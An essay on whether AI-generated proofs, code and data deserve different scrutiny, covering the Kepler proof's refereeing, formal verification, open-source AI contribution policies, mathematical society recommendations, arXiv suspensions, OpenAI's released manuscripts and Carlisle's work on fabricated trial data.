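In 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. The proof combined a long text with a lot of computation. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, while most journals use one to three.

The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture couldn't inspect all the code and data, so they tested the proof for consistency and tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind each step. Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the panel, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was sound but couldn't certify it. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the referees became exhausted and quit, and that full publication took nearly eight years. The journal's editors then adopted a policy for computer-assisted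 proofs, under which they would examine what authors had done to prevent errors but would not necessarily have the computer part checked line by line.

The writing, as well as the computation, made the proof hard to check. The manuscript's five papers varied in notation and definitions, and Hales and Ferguson had declined to spend another year rewriting them. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that a clearer manuscript might have led the referees to a definite answer. An equally untidy proof without any computation could also have exhausted them.

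Hales responded by organizing a formal proof, which a large international team completed in 2014 after an estimated 20 years of combined work. The blog post *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?* (2014) quotes Hales as saying that the technology "cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process," but disputes that referees are expendable.

Referees became less important for checking the steps, but they still had a role. An anonymous referee was among at least three groups that checked every part of the formal verification. People also had to compare statements by hand, because the team had proved one part in Isabelle and the rest in HOL Light. Somebody translated the Isabelle result into HOL Light, where it was assumed without proof. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

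The formal proof also differs from the one the twelve referees read. Hales rewrote the argument around another mathematician's way of dividing up space and replaced all the inequalities that the computers had to check. The project therefore showed that the conjecture is true, but not whether the 1998 manuscript contained an error. A referee has to judge the particular explanation submitted, and a formal proof of the same theorem by another route doesn't settle whether to print it.

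### What a machine-made proof may leave out

In *Discussion*, a November 2025 thread on a Lean forum, Buzzard, Rute and colleagues debated a proposal by the mathematician Emily Riehl. She wanted mathematicians to accept AI-generated text as a proof only if it had been formally verified, and said she was deliberately setting a higher standard than for human work.

Tao offered a reason for treating human and machine-generated proofs differently. People who search for a proof try several strategies, compare their ideas with earlier work and learn from what fails. Most of this benefits only them, but some of it reaches readers through the choice of notation or the order of the argument. Tao wrote that a machine-generated proof could pass every test and still lack this "penumbra of additional insight and understanding".

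Riehl cited Tao's point in defending the higher standard, but formal verification wouldn't supply the insight Tao thinks is missing. A proof assistant's kernel accepts a valid proof whether or not it is illuminating. If lack of insight is the problem, it would help more to ask for a better explanation.

Human papers can lack insight too. Timothy Chow noted in the same thread that mathematicians don't usually publish every failed approach, and may leave out too many. When a paper includes only the polished steps, readers have to rediscover why the obvious approach fails. AI systems can keep a fuller record of what was tried. Tao said that records of intermediate attempts by AlphaEvolve, an AI system he had used, were in some ways more interesting than its final results. But somebody still has to work out what can be learned from failed attempts before a record of them counts as an explanation.

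Joseph Myers suggested that an AI system might write a thousand tidy proofs based on awkward definitions without ever complaining about them, while a person writing the same proofs would probably get annoyed and change the definitions. This difference is plausible, but a referee can look for its effects in the definitions themselves.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that being correct isn't enough to make a proof valuable. The theorem also has to be relevant to mathematicians' goals, and much of the value lies in the definitions and techniques people develop while looking for a proof. They add that incorrect proofs can be valuable too. Kempe's, for example, introduced the approach that Appel and Haken eventually completed.

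On this view, a mathematician who spent two years on a proof may have done more for mathematics than someone who got an identical proof from an AI system, because the mathematician may have learned things that will help with the next problem or are worth teaching. But this doesn't give a referee a reason to check the AI-generated proof more closely, and having a human prove a dull theorem doesn't make it more useful to readers.

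Others would divide the work between computers and people. Asperti and colleagues quote the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who observed that proofs have traditionally shown both that a statement is true and why. In future, computers may certify that statements are true, leaving mathematicians to find explanations people can understand. The referee of a machine-checked paper would then mostly judge whether readers learned anything from it.

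*The Purpose of Proofs* asks whether you would be satisfied with a Lean-verified proof that P ≠ NP if you couldn't understand it. (P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.) You could reasonably believe the theorem and still be disappointed. A journal could announce that the result is settled and invite someone to explain the proof, as it could with an incomprehensible proof written by a person.

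Checking a proof and understanding it overlap, though. Someone who understands why a theorem is true is more likely to notice that its formal statement is too easy, and understanding the argument is the main way to check a proof written only in prose. Separating the two jobs therefore works best when a proof assistant's kernel has checked the proof and someone has carefully audited the statement.

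### Can an AI-made proof justify a theorem?

Tanswell and Berg argue for the stronger claim that an AI-made proof can't give properly mathematical justification, however reliable AI becomes, and that neither human checking nor a proof assistant can fix this.

Tanswell and Berg start by noting that mathematicians don't accept high reliability as a substitute for proof. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, checks whether a number is prime by running repeated random trials. A number that isn't prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each trial, so it has less than a one in a trillion chance of passing 20. People rely on this test, but passing it doesn't prove that a number is prime. Tanswell and Berg think that trusting a language model because of its track record is similar.

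Tanswell and Berg also argue that a good record can't show that a model uses mathematical concepts as people do. Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, imagined an operation called "quus", which gives the same answers as addition until the total exceeds some enormous number that nobody has reached. A model trained on finitely many examples might have learned quus, or a version of addition in which 2 + 2 = 5 only on line 1,389 of a proof. People learn from finitely many examples too, but Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows that such misunderstandings between people are rare and easy to correct.

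This is a good reason not to accept a theorem just because a model asserts it, but it is weaker once there is a proof to examine. If line 1,389 contains 2 + 2 = 5, the mistake is in the proof itself, and a kernel will reject it whatever the model meant by "+". If every line is valid, it doesn't matter whether the model would have made a mistake on some other problem. Tanswell and Berg accept that a proof could in principle provide justification if people could check it as they check traditional ones, but they think this possibility is "largely a mirage" for complex proofs.

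Their reason is that people are bad at watching for rare errors. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the creative work and a person only supervises it. They warn that as models improve, referees will find it harder to stay alert.

The referee's job can get harder even as fewer errors get through. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 AI-written papers are wrong and an alert referee catches 80% of them, letting 40 through. If a better model gets only 20 papers wrong and a bored referee catches half, 10 get through. Even a referee who caught none would let through only 20. A referee may also stop looking for mistakes when a human author is almost always right, because they expect to find none.

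The objection is stronger when it is about the kind of error. No competent mathematician gets the routine parts of a proof wrong, so referees can concentrate on the main ideas, whereas a model can make a mistake anywhere. Tanswell and Berg mention eye-tracking studies suggesting that mathematicians do read line by line, so referees may depend less on this shortcut than they think. Still, referees have some reason to read the routine parts of an AI-written proof more carefully when no kernel has checked it.

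Tanswell and Berg don't think a proof assistant solves the problem if a language model translates the prose into formal code, because the model may mistranslate it. Someone would have to check the translation, which is again a boring supervisory job. But an auditor only has to check the statement and its definitions, and would have to check those even if a person had written the translation.

### Asking the author

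One difference remains even when a human proof is unreadable: the person who worked it out can usually answer questions about it. Riehl says human proofs are more reliable than they look on paper partly because their authors can often supply missing arguments. Tanswell and Berg cite philosophers who compare a written proof to a travel diary, and you can ask a traveler about a day the diary skips.

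Chow gave an example from a prize committee he served on. The winning proof, of a conjecture in combinatorics, relied on a Mathematica notebook. When Chow tried to run everything, a crucial component was missing, so he emailed one of the authors and got the missing piece.

Eric Vergo, another participant in the thread, spent about 100 hours prompting Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to build a Lean project of more than 3,000 lines. It compiled, and he published the complete chat history. But he described himself as barely a mathematician and said he didn't understand some of the statements and techniques in the project. When others asked whether the theorem might be something other than it seemed, he said he didn't think so but was "genuinely unsure". A referee could have read how the proof was made, but would have had nobody who could explain it.

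A referee relies on whoever submits the proof to answer questions, and that person need not have found it. Johannes Schmitt told the forum that GPT-5 had found a proof of an open problem in geometry, and that he and several colleagues had checked all the mathematics. A referee with a question could ask Schmitt. Human authors can forget details or leave the field, as Ferguson did when he took a job at the US Department of Defense.

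A referee could also ask the model questions. This works better in mathematics than in software, where a model may invent a reason for a design choice. If the referee asks for a missing step in a proof and the model supplies a valid one, the gap is closed, even if the model only came up with the step when asked. But the referee will have to check the new step unless the submitter does.

The Kepler referees could ask the authors questions and still ran out of energy, so an author who can answer questions isn't always enough. Riehl suggested that as mathematical writing becomes easier to produce, authors should take over some of the work that readers now do. They could formalize the most delicate arguments in a supplement and use the paper itself to explain the ideas.

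## What do software projects, journals and preprint servers require of work made with AI?

Some software projects already make contributors do part of the reviewer's work, much as Riehl suggested mathematicians should. These projects, along with the organizations that publish and oversee mathematics, have adopted many rules about AI. Each rule does at least one of five things:

- bans AI-made work;
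- admits work only from people the project trusts;
- requires authors to disclose AI use;
- makes a person responsible for the work;
- demands extra checks.

Strictly speaking, only the last makes the amount of checking depend on where the work came from. A ban keeps work out without anyone checking it, and a project that requires disclosure may still review the work exactly as it reviews everything else.

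### How common the rules are

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for rules about AI in 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found them in 118. Of these, 60 welcome AI-assisted work and 32 permit it without encouraging it, so 78% allow it. The other 26 discourage or ban it. The rules require human oversight in 88 projects (74%) and disclosure of AI use in 60 (51%).

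The disclosure figure is slightly too high, because Hora and Robbes count Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, as requiring disclosure when it only encourages it. They also didn't count how many projects demand extra checks, so the survey can't show how often the origin of work changes how much checking it gets. The other 882 projects may have no rules about AI, or may keep them in files the search didn't cover.

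Projects that ban or discourage AI give different reasons. Immich, a photo storage program, asks people not to submit generated code because it tends to need a lot of back-and-forth. Mastodon, a social network, wants to reinforce "genuine human interaction". The file server copyparty advertises itself as "100% organic, free-range, human-written software". Immich's reason would no longer apply if generated code got better, but evidence about error rates wouldn't affect the other two reasons because they aren't about errors.

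### Admitting people instead of patches

Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, has some of the best-known rules on contributions made with AI. When its maintainers tightened them in a January pull request, they called the change "an anti-idiot stance", not an anti-AI one (Ghostty, 2026). They use AI daily and wanted good contributions "regardless of how they are made".

Under Ghostty's *AI POLICY*, anyone who submits bad work that is clearly AI-made goes on a public list of denounced contributors. The project blocks them from contributing again, and other projects can use the list. Ghostty's maintainers are exempt from all its AI rules because they have "proven themselves trustworthy". An AI-written patch from an outside contributor therefore has to meet conditions that the same patch from a maintainer would not.

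Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, has turned this idea into a tool called Vouch. As Willison explains, people can't contribute to a project that uses it until someone the project trusts has vouched for them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds.

Software projects relied on contributors' track records long before AI. In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, Ashley Wolf compares Vouch to Drupal's contributor credits and to the trust scores on Advogato, an early site for free software developers. She also mentions the Linux kernel's chain of sign-offs, in which the people who handle a patch sign their names to it.

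A maintainer can learn more from a contributor's good record than from the label "AI", but a record of careful handwritten code may not show how well someone supervises an agent. Ghostty's exemption relies on the assumption that good judgment in writing code carries over to supervising agents. That is plausible for people who use AI every day but harder to know for someone who has just started.

Newcomers also can't build a record if nobody accepts their work. Wolf acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, tries to protect them by advising new contributors to start with small changes they fully understand. It also forbids anyone to use AI on the easy tasks it sets aside for beginners, because an automated fix would take away someone's chance to learn.

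### Disclosure and someone to answer for the work

The Kubernetes project, whose software runs programs across many computers, requires contributors to disclose any AI help with a pull request. According to the project's *Open source maintainership in the age of AI*, the disclosure can be a single sentence and is meant to let reviewers "apply appropriate scrutiny". Each reviewer decides what scrutiny is appropriate.

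Kubernetes has stricter rules on responsibility. Contributors may not have an AI system answer reviewers' comments, and reviewers will close a pull request if the person who sent it can't explain the changes. Kubernetes also forbids listing an AI system as a co-author or adding an "assisted-by" line, to make clear that a person is accountable. Software automatically flags pull requests that list an AI co-author, because every co-author must have signed a license agreement and an AI agent can't sign one.

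The Linux kernel, LLVM and the OpenInfra Foundation's *ai policy*, which covers the OpenStack cloud software, recommend adding a line that names the AI tool, while Kubernetes prohibits it. All four want a person to be responsible for the code, but they disagree about whether naming a tool makes it less clear who that person is. In the kernel, the line goes next to a separate human signature. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add that signature, because only a person can legally certify that they have the right to submit the code.

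The kernel's "Assisted-by" line used to name the specific model. In July, Brauner (2026) shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants*, arguing that model names gave companies free advertising and were of little or no use to readers. But models differ widely, as their FrontierCode scores showed. With the shorter line, anyone who later wanted to compare how often different models' patches broke the kernel would have to find the model names elsewhere.

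Projects also disagree about how much AI use contributors should disclose. Ghostty asks them to disclose all of it, including the tool and the extent of its help. Fedora, a version of Linux, exempts routine help with spelling and grammar in its *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*. ClickHouse, a database, requires no disclosure and compares AI to a keyboard. Hora and Robbes criticize projects that ask for disclosure of "significant" or "meaningful" use without defining it, since honest contributors could read those words differently.

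Rules about responsibility don't need to mention AI. Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, expects contributors to be able to explain every line of their code, whether they or an AI system wrote it. The same rule would also keep out code that someone pasted from the internet without understanding it.

Software projects that exclude agents working on their own do so mainly because nobody would be responsible for the work. LLVM bans agents that act without a person's approval, including ones that post review comments. OpenInfra also rejects fully autonomous submissions, explaining that they leave nobody to maintain the work or follow up on problems. It accepts well-documented automated processes if a person or team takes responsibility for them. LLVM has also made an exception for a bot that maintains some of its build files.

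### Cheap to write, expensive to review

The maintainers of Kyverno, a tool that enforces rules on Kubernetes systems, once found that someone had opened 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. Writing for the CNCF, the foundation that supports both projects, they recall that the number alone discouraged one maintainer. Someone would still have to read and understand every change to know whether it was any good.

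As Wolf notes, contributions now take less work to create but no less work to review. This difference can justify a new rule even if AI-written patches are as good as human-written ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a team has ten hours a week for reviews and receives ten patches, 60% of them correct. It spends an hour on each and accepts all the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, so about 6% of the patches it accepts are wrong. Then AI raises the number of patches to 50 a week, still 60% correct. To read them all, the team can spend only 12 minutes on each. If it now accepts 30% of the wrong ones, about 17% of the patches it accepts are wrong. The risk that an accepted patch is wrong has nearly tripled, even for patches from people who have never used AI.

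The team could instead keep spending an hour on each patch and leave 40 unread every week. That would keep the error rate down, but careful contributors would have to wait while the team reviewed careless patches.

Faster writing can also lower the average quality of submissions, even if the AI system writes as well as the contributors do. Suppose a contributor values a merged patch as much as five hours of their time. If a patch takes two hours to write, it is worth submitting only if its chance of acceptance is above 40%. If it takes three minutes, the chance only has to be above 1%. The contributor has no reason to consider the hour a maintainer will spend reviewing it.

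In the past, LLVM's maintainers often reviewed any change people sent them, because the effort behind it suggested that the contributor might stay and help for years. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* reports that nuisance contributions written with AI increased over 2025. The project had always received some nuisance contributions, but had managed without a formal policy against them.

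LLVM's "golden rule" is now that a change should be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. The project calls a change that fails this test "extractive". Maintainers can label such a change so that other reviewers don't spend time on it, ask the contributor to justify it, and ask moderators to lock the discussion if the change doesn't improve. LLVM says the best remedies are to make the change smaller, simpler or more useful.

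This argument doesn't require projects to single out AI. A sprawling handwritten patch can also take more of reviewers' time than it is worth, and curl's limit of two open pull requests applies to everyone. But 50 patches contain five times as many useful ones as ten of the same quality, so a project that rations submissions and turns most of them away loses useful work. It may do better to have contributors use some of the time they saved on writing to make their patches easier to check.

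### Rules that demand extra checks

The Linux kernel has the clearest rule of this kind. Under its guidelines, anyone who uses a tool to generate a contribution should "expect additional scrutiny in proportion to how much of it was generated". Dan Carpenter proposed a similar rule on the mailing list. The kernel's rule covers AI and older tools, such as scripts that rewrite code by matching patterns, but not spelling corrections or the mechanical renaming of variables.

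Maintainers decide how to apply the rule, so two of them could treat the same patch quite differently without breaking the rules. They may ask for more tests, review human work before generated work, ask how the model was trained, or suggest a better prompt instead of correcting the code line by line. They may also reject a series of patches without a detailed review if the contributor can't defend it.

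The kernel's instructions for bugs found by AI are more specific. The assistant must:

1. try to write a *reproducer*, a small program that makes the bug happen, unless the bug is trivial;
2. stop if the bug turns out not to be real;
3. write a fix, and test it with the reproducer or by repeating the full analysis;
4. state plainly anything it couldn't build, test or reproduce;
5. leave the result for a person to review and send.

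The kernel's developers say that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. They insist that AI-assisted reports include a fix because an assistant that can find a bug can nearly always fix it too. A volunteer who noticed a crash might need days to fix it, so requiring a fix from everyone could discourage useful reports. This difference is a good reason to ask more of AI-assisted work, even if its reports are no less accurate. A reproducer also gives maintainers something they can run themselves, whoever wrote it.

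It is less clear how consistently anyone applies these rules. The It's FOSS article *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that kernel developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus at a 2025 maintainers' meeting. The document came out with Linux 7.0, but Levin had promised only to write the rules down, not to enforce them.

Extra evidence can reduce the need for review. LLVM's example of a good contribution is a pull request that includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimization preserves a program's behavior. LLVM calls such a proof "a strong signal of value and correctness". The proof would be just as useful if a person had written the optimization.

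OpenInfra's approach is the opposite of the kernel's. In the version of its policy dated 25 September 2026, "neither a higher nor a lower bar applies because a tool was involved", and reviewers may not reject a change because of its AI label. Yet its checklist gives reviewers one extra task for labelled changes, which is to verify that the changes explain their context well enough for people to understand their purpose and origin.

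These two instructions are compatible. A project can hold all code to the same standard but ask for different evidence that AI-written code meets it, just as an airline can require the same eyesight of all its pilots but test the older ones more often.

### What mathematicians have asked for

The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group published on 2 June 2026 after a conference in the Netherlands. Its drafters want mathematical societies to hold results obtained by automated techniques to "standards that address the risks raised by those techniques". They give four examples, each of which fits a different risk:

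| Example | Risk it could reduce | When it would also help with human work |
|---|---|---|
| A person describes the central arguments | Nobody understands why the proof works | When a proof is long or badly written |
| Formal verification, where appropriate | A plausible step is wrong | When the proof is delicate |
| Checking theory and computation against each other | The text and the program disagree | When the proof relies on a program |
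| Outside review before submission | Referees spend their time on basic errors | When the author is inexperienced or working outside their field |

All four could improve human papers too, but a journal can't require all of them for every paper. The drafters believe that wrong arguments more often look right when AI wrote them. If so, an hour of formal verification should prevent more errors in AI-written papers than in human ones. The drafters warn that a formalized proof can also look right when it is wrong, because someone can mistranslate a statement into code.

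The declaration's advice to authors is mostly about disclosure and responsibility. Papers should have a section on the tools and computing resources used. Only human authors should take credit and answer for errors, including missing citations. If the publisher allows referees to use AI, those who do should say how they used it.

According to the declaration, many journals, publishers and professional organizations already have guidelines on disclosing tools. Editors can learn from these disclosures how a paper was made, but the guidelines, like the Kubernetes rule, leave open what a referee should do with that information. The *Annals of Mathematics* went further after its experience with the Kepler conjecture and adopted a separate policy for computer-assisted proofs. The declaration's drafters want mathematical societies to lead in adding to journals' rules, but the declaration is not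 binding.

In September, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) announced its formation at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September, it published its recommendations as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, where it first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

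For companies that do it anyway, the group divides papers by whether anyone understands them. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs apply, so that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands it yet, the company should:

- search the literature and cite whoever had the ideas first, even if the model found them independently;
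- have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper;
- deposit the paper in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the model's name, its prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost;
- formalize the proof as far as possible, and include a statement file for Lean's comparator tool;
- explain how it chose the problems, and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve.

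The last item would help readers judge search pressure, which they can't do from the successes alone. The group also wants companies to help pay for the work of understanding their results, with independent nonprofits deciding who gets the money.

Understanding is a better dividing line than authorship. A mathematician who gets a proof from a model and then masters it follows the ordinary rules. But someone has to decide whether an author "fully understands" a paper, and authors can overestimate their own understanding. A referee could test it by asking the author to explain a difficult step, or to say what would fail if one of the theorem's assumptions were dropped.

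### arXiv's suspensions

Mathematicians and physicists usually post papers on the preprint server arXiv before a journal reviews them. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that arXiv may suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, says it needs "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" to do so. Examples include references to papers that don't exist, and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

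arXiv treats an obvious error as a sign that nobody read the paper before submitting it. The rule doesn't penalize AI use itself, so an author may use a model for every paragraph as long as they correct its mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 20 unchecked papers contains a nonexistent reference, but only one in 10,000 papers that their authors have checked does. Finding one would then multiply the odds that nobody had checked the paper by 500. An editor can look up a reference in a minute, whereas finding a subtle gap in a proof might take a week.

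The rule does nothing about an unchecked paper with perfect references and a false theorem. Sigurðsson expects tools for catching AI-generated papers to be useful only briefly, because models improve and authors react to what arXiv does.

After the suspension, arXiv in some cases accepts an author's new papers only if they have already passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference. It typically lifts this condition after three such papers. This stricter check is based on the author's record and would apply even to a paper the author wrote without AI.

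arXiv normally holds all of a paper's co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. It makes an exception for scientific collaborations with thousands of members. There it relies on the collaboration to find and discipline whoever posted the paper, though it may suspend that person as well.

As with software, the pressure comes from the number of submissions. Sigurðsson says that rejections have risen and the number of papers held for closer review has risen faster, putting a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators. arXiv describes the suspensions as stricter enforcement of existing standards, not a new standard for AI.

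### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on GitHub, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction.

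Three withdrawals in 722 is about 0.4%, but this isn't a reliable error rate, because people can't have checked more than a small part of the collection in a day. The withdrawals show that errors can spread through a collection like this. When several manuscripts depend on one construction, referees should check that construction first, and they can identify those manuscripts without knowing anything about the author.

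About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code that readers can check by computer. Lean's proof-checking kernel would have rejected a complete formal proof that depended on the wrong sign. But according to Buzzard's blog Xena, the code doesn't always state the manuscript's main theorem.

Suppose a referee needs 20 hours to check a manuscript without code, but only three to audit the formal statement of one with code (both figures are invented). Checking all 722 manuscripts without using any code would take about 14,400 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. If the code covered the main theorem in all of the 45% that have it, the total would fall to about 8,900 hours. All of these manuscripts have the same origin, so referees couldn't use a rule based on origin alone to decide where to save time.

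OpenAI followed some of the Advisory Group's recommendations better than others. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the reported progress covers roughly 9% of them. Readers can see that the model failed on thousands of problems, but not how hard those problems were. OpenAI also posted the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository, although the group had asked for one that no AI company controlled.

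Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) point out in *oai-math-revised* that the manuscripts can also be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. On 24 October they invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help improve the manuscripts, and asked for volunteers to review the revisions in each field. In November, a committee of mathematicians introduced MathHelm (2026), a site for discussing AI-generated papers.

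So volunteers were doing work that the Advisory Group had said companies should do before release. The group accepted that current models might not write or cite as well as mathematicians, but thought companies should still get as close as they could.

Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, describes a $15 million Simons Foundation program, with contributions from Anthropic and OpenAI, that will help mathematicians use AI and develop standards for evaluating it. An independent foundation is running the call for proposals, which is close to what the Advisory Group wanted. But Torres notes that the companies are helping to fund the standards that will govern their own tools.

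Better checking would not satisfy every critic. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that mathematicians never asked for this work and that OpenAI ignored the Advisory Group's first request, which was to stop testing such problems on internal models. Both objections would apply even if all 722 manuscripts were correct and beautifully written.

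### Should there be one standard for everyone?

In *This is normal bad work*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) argues that mathematicians can judge OpenAI's release without special rules for AI. Huiberts says anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new, credit other people's ideas and improve on poor explanations. An author who doesn't will have to revise the paper or see it rejected. Huiberts finds that OpenAI failed on attribution, split its results across too many files and published serious errors, and thinks a person who did the same would get the same response.

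OpenAI had faced a similar demand in August, when some mathematicians accused it of research misconduct over earlier results. One of them, Francesco Fournier-Facio, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) that the company should be held to "the same academic standards that we are", since it was now taking full part in research. OpenAI replied that it was already meeting those standards and took responsibility for the correctness of its results.

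Open source projects have always judged each contribution on its merits, and the Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* says that the development and review of AI-generated code "should be treated no differently". But the foundation lets individual projects write their own rules, and the Linux kernel project asks for extra scrutiny.

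Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes an unusual standard for credit, separate from the one for correctness. No paper would get credit for anything ordinary AI tools could have done, even if the author did it by hand. Authors would then gain nothing by hiding AI use, and editors wouldn't need detectors, which Guo considers unreliable. The drawback is that mathematicians who did routine work themselves would get no credit for it. To establish correctness, Guo still wants repeated, independent and adversarial checking of what AI tools produce.

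Max Lieblich, whose essay Torres summarizes, would extend equal treatment to authorship. Lieblich thinks asking people to "disclose" AI use makes it sound shameful, and proposes naming an AI system as a co-author when its contribution is substantial and thanking it when its help is minor. This would show readers where a result came from. But it conflicts with the Leiden Declaration and the Kubernetes rules, which reserve authorship for people because an author has to answer for mistakes. A model can't answer for mistakes after its developer has withdrawn it.

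A single standard has a clear advantage over a rule aimed at AI, because it also applies to bad human work. In practice, though, it can require different things of different authors. A mathematician who has spent two years on a proof has usually searched the literature, explained the argument to colleagues and rewritten the confusing parts, so a journal doesn't need a rule requiring this. An AI company can publish a proof without anyone having done these things. Much of what the Advisory Group asks of the company in its list is work a careful human author would have done anyway.

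Some of the requested items go beyond what mathematicians normally publish, including prompts, costs and the number of comparable problems they failed to solve. If the reason for requesting these is search pressure, it would be fair to ask the same of a person who ran an automated search over thousands of cases and wrote up the one that worked.

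## Is the answer different for data?

A proof contains its own justification, but the numbers in a dataset are evidence only if somebody actually measured them. Two identical tables can therefore differ as evidence if one was measured and the other was made up.

Suppose a nurse measures the blood pressure of four people before and after they take a new drug:

| Patient | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
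| 1 | 152 | 141 |
| 2 | 147 | 139 |
| 3 | 160 | 148 |
| 4 | 155 | 146 |

Suppose a nurse records eight numbers in a test of a drug, and the average falls by 10 points. Someone else asks a language model for plausible results and happens to get the same eight numbers. Every statistical test will give the same answer for both tables. But even if the drug works, only the nurse's table is evidence about it, because the nurse's readings would probably have been different if the drug did nothing, whereas the model's numbers would have been the same.

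Checking the numbers could expose a crude fake, for example by finding a reading of 1,520. But if a fake is good enough to pass every time, the false-pass rate *f* is 1, and the formula for the risk after a pass reduces to 1 − *p*. This is the same as the risk before the check, so the check doesn't screen off origin at all.

### What a spreadsheet can reveal

Checks catch some fabricators because most are careless. Carlisle, an editor at the medical journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020 (*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, 2020). Carlisle found false data in 73 (14%) and classed 43 as "zombie" trials because they were so badly flawed. "False data" included copied rows, impossible values and wrong calculations, so some cases may have been honest mistakes.

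One of Carlisle's checks needed only the averages printed in each trial's paper. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups should differ in age, height and weight about as much as chance predicts. For each trial, Carlisle calculated the probability of figures at least that surprising. Chance alone would put about five of the 526 trials below 1%, but 25 fell below it. However, 61 of the 73 trials known to contain false data passed the check. As a result, 12% of the trials that passed had known false data, compared with 14% of all the trials.

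Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 without one (2%). This comparison exaggerates the benefit of spreadsheets, because the journal often asked for them from trials it already doubted. A better comparison is between the periods before and after March 2019, when the journal began routinely requesting spreadsheets for trials from some countries. The share of trials with a spreadsheet rose from 5% to 65%, and the share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29%. The trials themselves are unlikely to have got so much worse so quickly.

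Fabrication can be hard to see even with a spreadsheet. Carlisle edited one paper through several revisions before noticing repeated sequences of numbers in its data. The authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. In another spreadsheet, with 536 rows, Carlisle found copied segments only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight, when the journal had already published the trial.

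These methods can show that data are unreliable, but not why. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025) argues that only an investigation can distinguish fraud from honest error, and that readers mainly need to know whether they can rely on the publication.

### Asking for data by country

At first, *Anaesthesia* asked for patient data only when a trial looked suspicious. In early 2019 it began asking for them from every trial submitted from Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

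Carlisle's stated reason was that these countries sent the most manuscripts. That doesn't obviously explain the whole list, since Iran and Turkey sent eight trials each over the three years while France, which wasn't on the list, sent 21, though the journal may have been counting all papers, not just trials. Carlisle also defends using prior information, arguing that a judgment about data should take account of how common false data are, but asks whether that information should include an author's country, institution or co-authors.

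In an accompanying editorial, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, Ioannidis (2020) accepts that lower suspicion of other countries may be appropriate, but says the trials that Carlisle examined closely are a biased sample. Ioannidis also warns that a clean spreadsheet doesn't prove a trial is genuine, because fabricators in the United States or Europe may be better at avoiding detection.

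Carlisle's country-by-country figures allow a rough comparison for the year after the rule began:

| Where the trial took place | Spreadsheets examined | Contained false data | Judged fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven listed countries | 108 | 48 (44%) | 34 (31%) |
| All other countries | 29 | 12 (41%) | 1 (3%) |

The 29 weren't a random sample either, because the journal requested them for other reasons, such as having provisionally accepted the paper. Still, they give little support to the idea that false data of any kind were much rarer elsewhere; all three Swiss spreadsheets, for example, contained some.

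Fatal flaws were much more common in trials from the listed countries, but Carlisle knew where each trial came from when judging it. Carlisle acknowledges being less inclined to believe a trial if its authors had submitted a zombie trial before, and wonders whether this magnified any personal bias against China and Egypt. Origin therefore affected who had to supply data and how Carlisle judged some of those data. A second analyst who didn't know the country could have tested for this bias, but Ioannidis notes that Carlisle reported no measure of agreement between analysts.

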